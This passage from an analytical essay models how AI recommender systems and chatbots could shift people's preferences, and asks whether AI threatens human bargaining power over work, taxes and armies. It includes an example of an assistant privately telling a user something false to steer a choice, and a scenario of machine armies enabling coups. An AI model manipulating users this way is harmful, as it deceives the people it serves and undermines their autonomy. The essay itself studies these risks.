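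Suppose Daniel's underlying preference is for a quiet beach (*h* = 0) and the system steers him toward a resort (*m* = 1). If *a* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1, he settles at 0.33, still closer to the beach. If *a* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.4, he settles at 0.89.

Real systems often do something in between, following a customer while slightly favouring what pays better. If the system always pushes towards a point *d* above Daniel's present want, he settles at *h* + (*c*/*a*) × *d*. When *d* is 0.1, the first pair of weights moves him by 0.05. The second pair moves him by 0.8, because the system keeps setting its target a little above his want as it rises. A company could truthfully say that it never shows Daniel anything far from his current taste, and he could still end up a long way from where he began.

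Rival sellers help if they push in different directions. If a resort chain pushes towards 1 and a camping company pushes equally hard towards −1, their average target is 0 and Daniel stays at the beach. This is Hayek's case, in which no single producer determines what people want. But competition gives Daniel little protection if the sellers all want him to spend more. If a mid-priced hotel at 0.5 replaces the camping company, the average target is 0.75, and he settles at 0.25 with the first pair of weights or 0.67 with the second.

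In these terms, the continuation view is that *c* will grow and *a* will shrink while everything else stays the same. The break Duvenaud expects is a change in what determines *s*. Companies that need Daniel's money can't push him for long towards something he hates, and cultures that needed living hosts couldn't keep a target that killed those hosts. A system that needed neither his money nor his survival could have any target at all. Both views can be right, and the two changes would make each other worse, since a strange target does little damage while *c* is small.

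The most serious omission is that *h* is itself partly cultural. Daniel's idea of a good night's sleep may owe something to holidays his parents chose, and Bowles's evidence suggests that much of what we call experience has a history like this. Suppose *h* also moves 1% of the way towards *w* in each period. Daniel then has no fixed anchor, so if *m* stays fixed, he eventually reaches it with either pair of weights. *h* needs more than 200 periods to get halfway with the first pair, and about 80 with the second. If a period is a year, few advertisers or regimes have pursued one target for as long as the first would take, whereas the second is about one lifetime.

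So an objector can hold that culture shapes all our wants and still have a reason to care about AI, because slow influence gives rivals, accidents and later generations time to change its direction. The model leaves out a lot, including that people resist pressure they notice, influence one another, and want more things than one number can describe. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *c* for any real system.

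### Older and newer persuaders

Whether AI has made the weights more like the second pair depends on how its influence works in practice.

| | Newspapers, broadcasters and advertisers | Recommender systems and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Usually many, except under a dictatorship | Many companies can buy advertisements, but one company controls each feed or assistant |
| Precision | Much the same message for everyone, or for a district | A different message for each person |
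| Privacy | Competitors, reporters and neighbours can see the message | Often only the user and the company can see it |
| Speed | Months or years to learn what worked | Seconds to record a response, and days or weeks to adjust |
| Leaving | People can switch off or buy another paper | People can close the app, but this costs more as work and friendships come to depend on it |
| Need for people | Needs buyers, voters, staff or soldiers | Needs users and their money for now |

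AI's precision in tailoring persuasion to each person gets most of the attention but has the least evidence behind it. In experiments so far, giving a chatbot personal details about someone has made it only slightly more persuasive, though none of the chatbots had years of conversations with that person to draw on.

Privacy may matter more, because it weakens competition. Hayek and Ingham both rely on competitors to counter each other's influence, but competitors can answer only the claims they know about. Reporters on Fifth Avenue could see the cigarette march and suspect a stunt. If an assistant wrongly tells Daniel that a quiet beach is overcrowded, neither the hotels on that beach nor his neighbours hear it. Priests and doorstep salesmen also spoke to people in private, but each could reach only a few people a day. A single company can now hold millions of private conversations at once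 and adjust all of them together.

Speed matters mainly because people learn to protect themselves slowly. Kulveit and colleagues describe how society became more aware of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds through painful experience over a few decades, and they fear that AI will produce new versions faster than people can learn to recognise them. This fear is reasonable for scams and propaganda, but it is less clear that deep wants can change nearly as fast. A system can test a thousand headlines in an afternoon, but the experiments on real feeds found modest changes in attitudes after weeks, and often none.

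Leaving could become harder without anybody forcing people to stay. Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely situation with the law, where people can hardly manage without a lawyer. Duvenaud expects that people will sometimes notice an AI system's biases and keep relying on it, because it will still be the most trustworthy source almost anyone has. He compares this to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political subjects but still usually the best place to look. That is a sensible choice for each reader, but it means that knowing about a bias does not free people from it, which is a problem for any remedy that consists only of a warning label.

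The last row of the table separates the two views most clearly, and in that row present AI still resembles earlier influences on wants. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising needs customers who have money and come back, so it has reason to keep them fond of the product and some reason to keep them solvent. The continuation view therefore fits today's evidence better. The predicted break depends on AI doing most of the work, which would change what companies and governments need from people.

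### Work, taxes and soldiers

The broadest form of the objection covers people's work and obedience as well as their wants. Suppose a baker gets up at four only because her school taught her to value punctuality. Her town still goes without bread if she falls ill or moves away, so it has a reason to treat her decently wherever her sense of duty came from.

The same holds for taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their people for labour, revenue and military service. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours a similar account, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began to educate its people in the eighteenth century because armies of ordinary men with muskets were beating knights and badly armed peasants, and such armies needed some schooling. The elites didn't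 want a more capable population, but military competition left them little choice.

Prussian schools also taught obedience, but a state takes the trouble to teach obedience only to people whose obedience it needs. Similarly, Ingham's adviser deceives the autocrat because the autocrat's opinion decides the policy. Heavy spending on propaganda and advertising is therefore some evidence that the audience has power.

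The objection has more force when applied to people's willingness to refuse. Being needed guarantees people only a minimum. Duvenaud says that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, and that even the worst regimes kill only a small fraction of their people. But he also names Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of around a fifth of the population or more in under four years. To get much more than the minimum, people have to be willing to strike, resign, desert or protest. A ruler who can influence their wants can make them less willing, so here it does matter who formed those wants. The record suggests that rulers have seldom controlled people's wants completely, as the French mutinies of 1917 and the East German protests of 1989 showed.

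AI threatens this kind of power in a way that propaganda doesn't, because if nobody needs people's work, a strike costs the employer nothing, however determined the strikers are. Duvenaud's example is the convoy of Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine requirement at the border, drove to the capital and sounded their horns for weeks. He expects that in future people won't have big trucks. He also believes that Canada ended its lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because the economy needed people back at work, though he offers no evidence that this mattered more than public impatience.

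Armies are the most worrying case. A coup leader who announces on the radio that he is president has to persuade many officers and soldiers to go along with him, and anyone can check his claim by calling a soldier they know. A soldier's loyalty makes the coup harder even if it is the product of a lifetime of flags and anthems. If the army consists of machines, the coup leader needs only the few people with administrator access.

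States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Kulveit and his co-authors say that such states can act more independently of their citizens, and Duvenaud gives Saudi Arabia as an example, where many people have comfortable jobs and very little political freedom. He also mentions Norway, where a strong democratic government shared the oil wealth. Norway had democratic institutions before the money arrived, and they seem to have protected people, so a government needing its people less may not be enough to produce a bad result. The test is only partial because both countries still needed people to staff their offices, hospitals and armies.

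Davidson argues that the end of wages need not disempower everyone. People would still own companies and land, and governments could tax what AI systems earn and share out the revenue. He expects power to become concentrated in a small group of owners and officials, and thinks it much less likely that all humans would lose it. Most people would still lose much of their influence. The small group's wants would steer society, and an objector could ask where those wants came from too.

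Persuasion would probably matter most during this change. While people's votes can still block something, Duvenaud expects strong pressure to produce AI systems that change their minds. Once people can no longer block anything, he thinks what they do won't matter much, so there would be little reason to spend money on influencing what they want.
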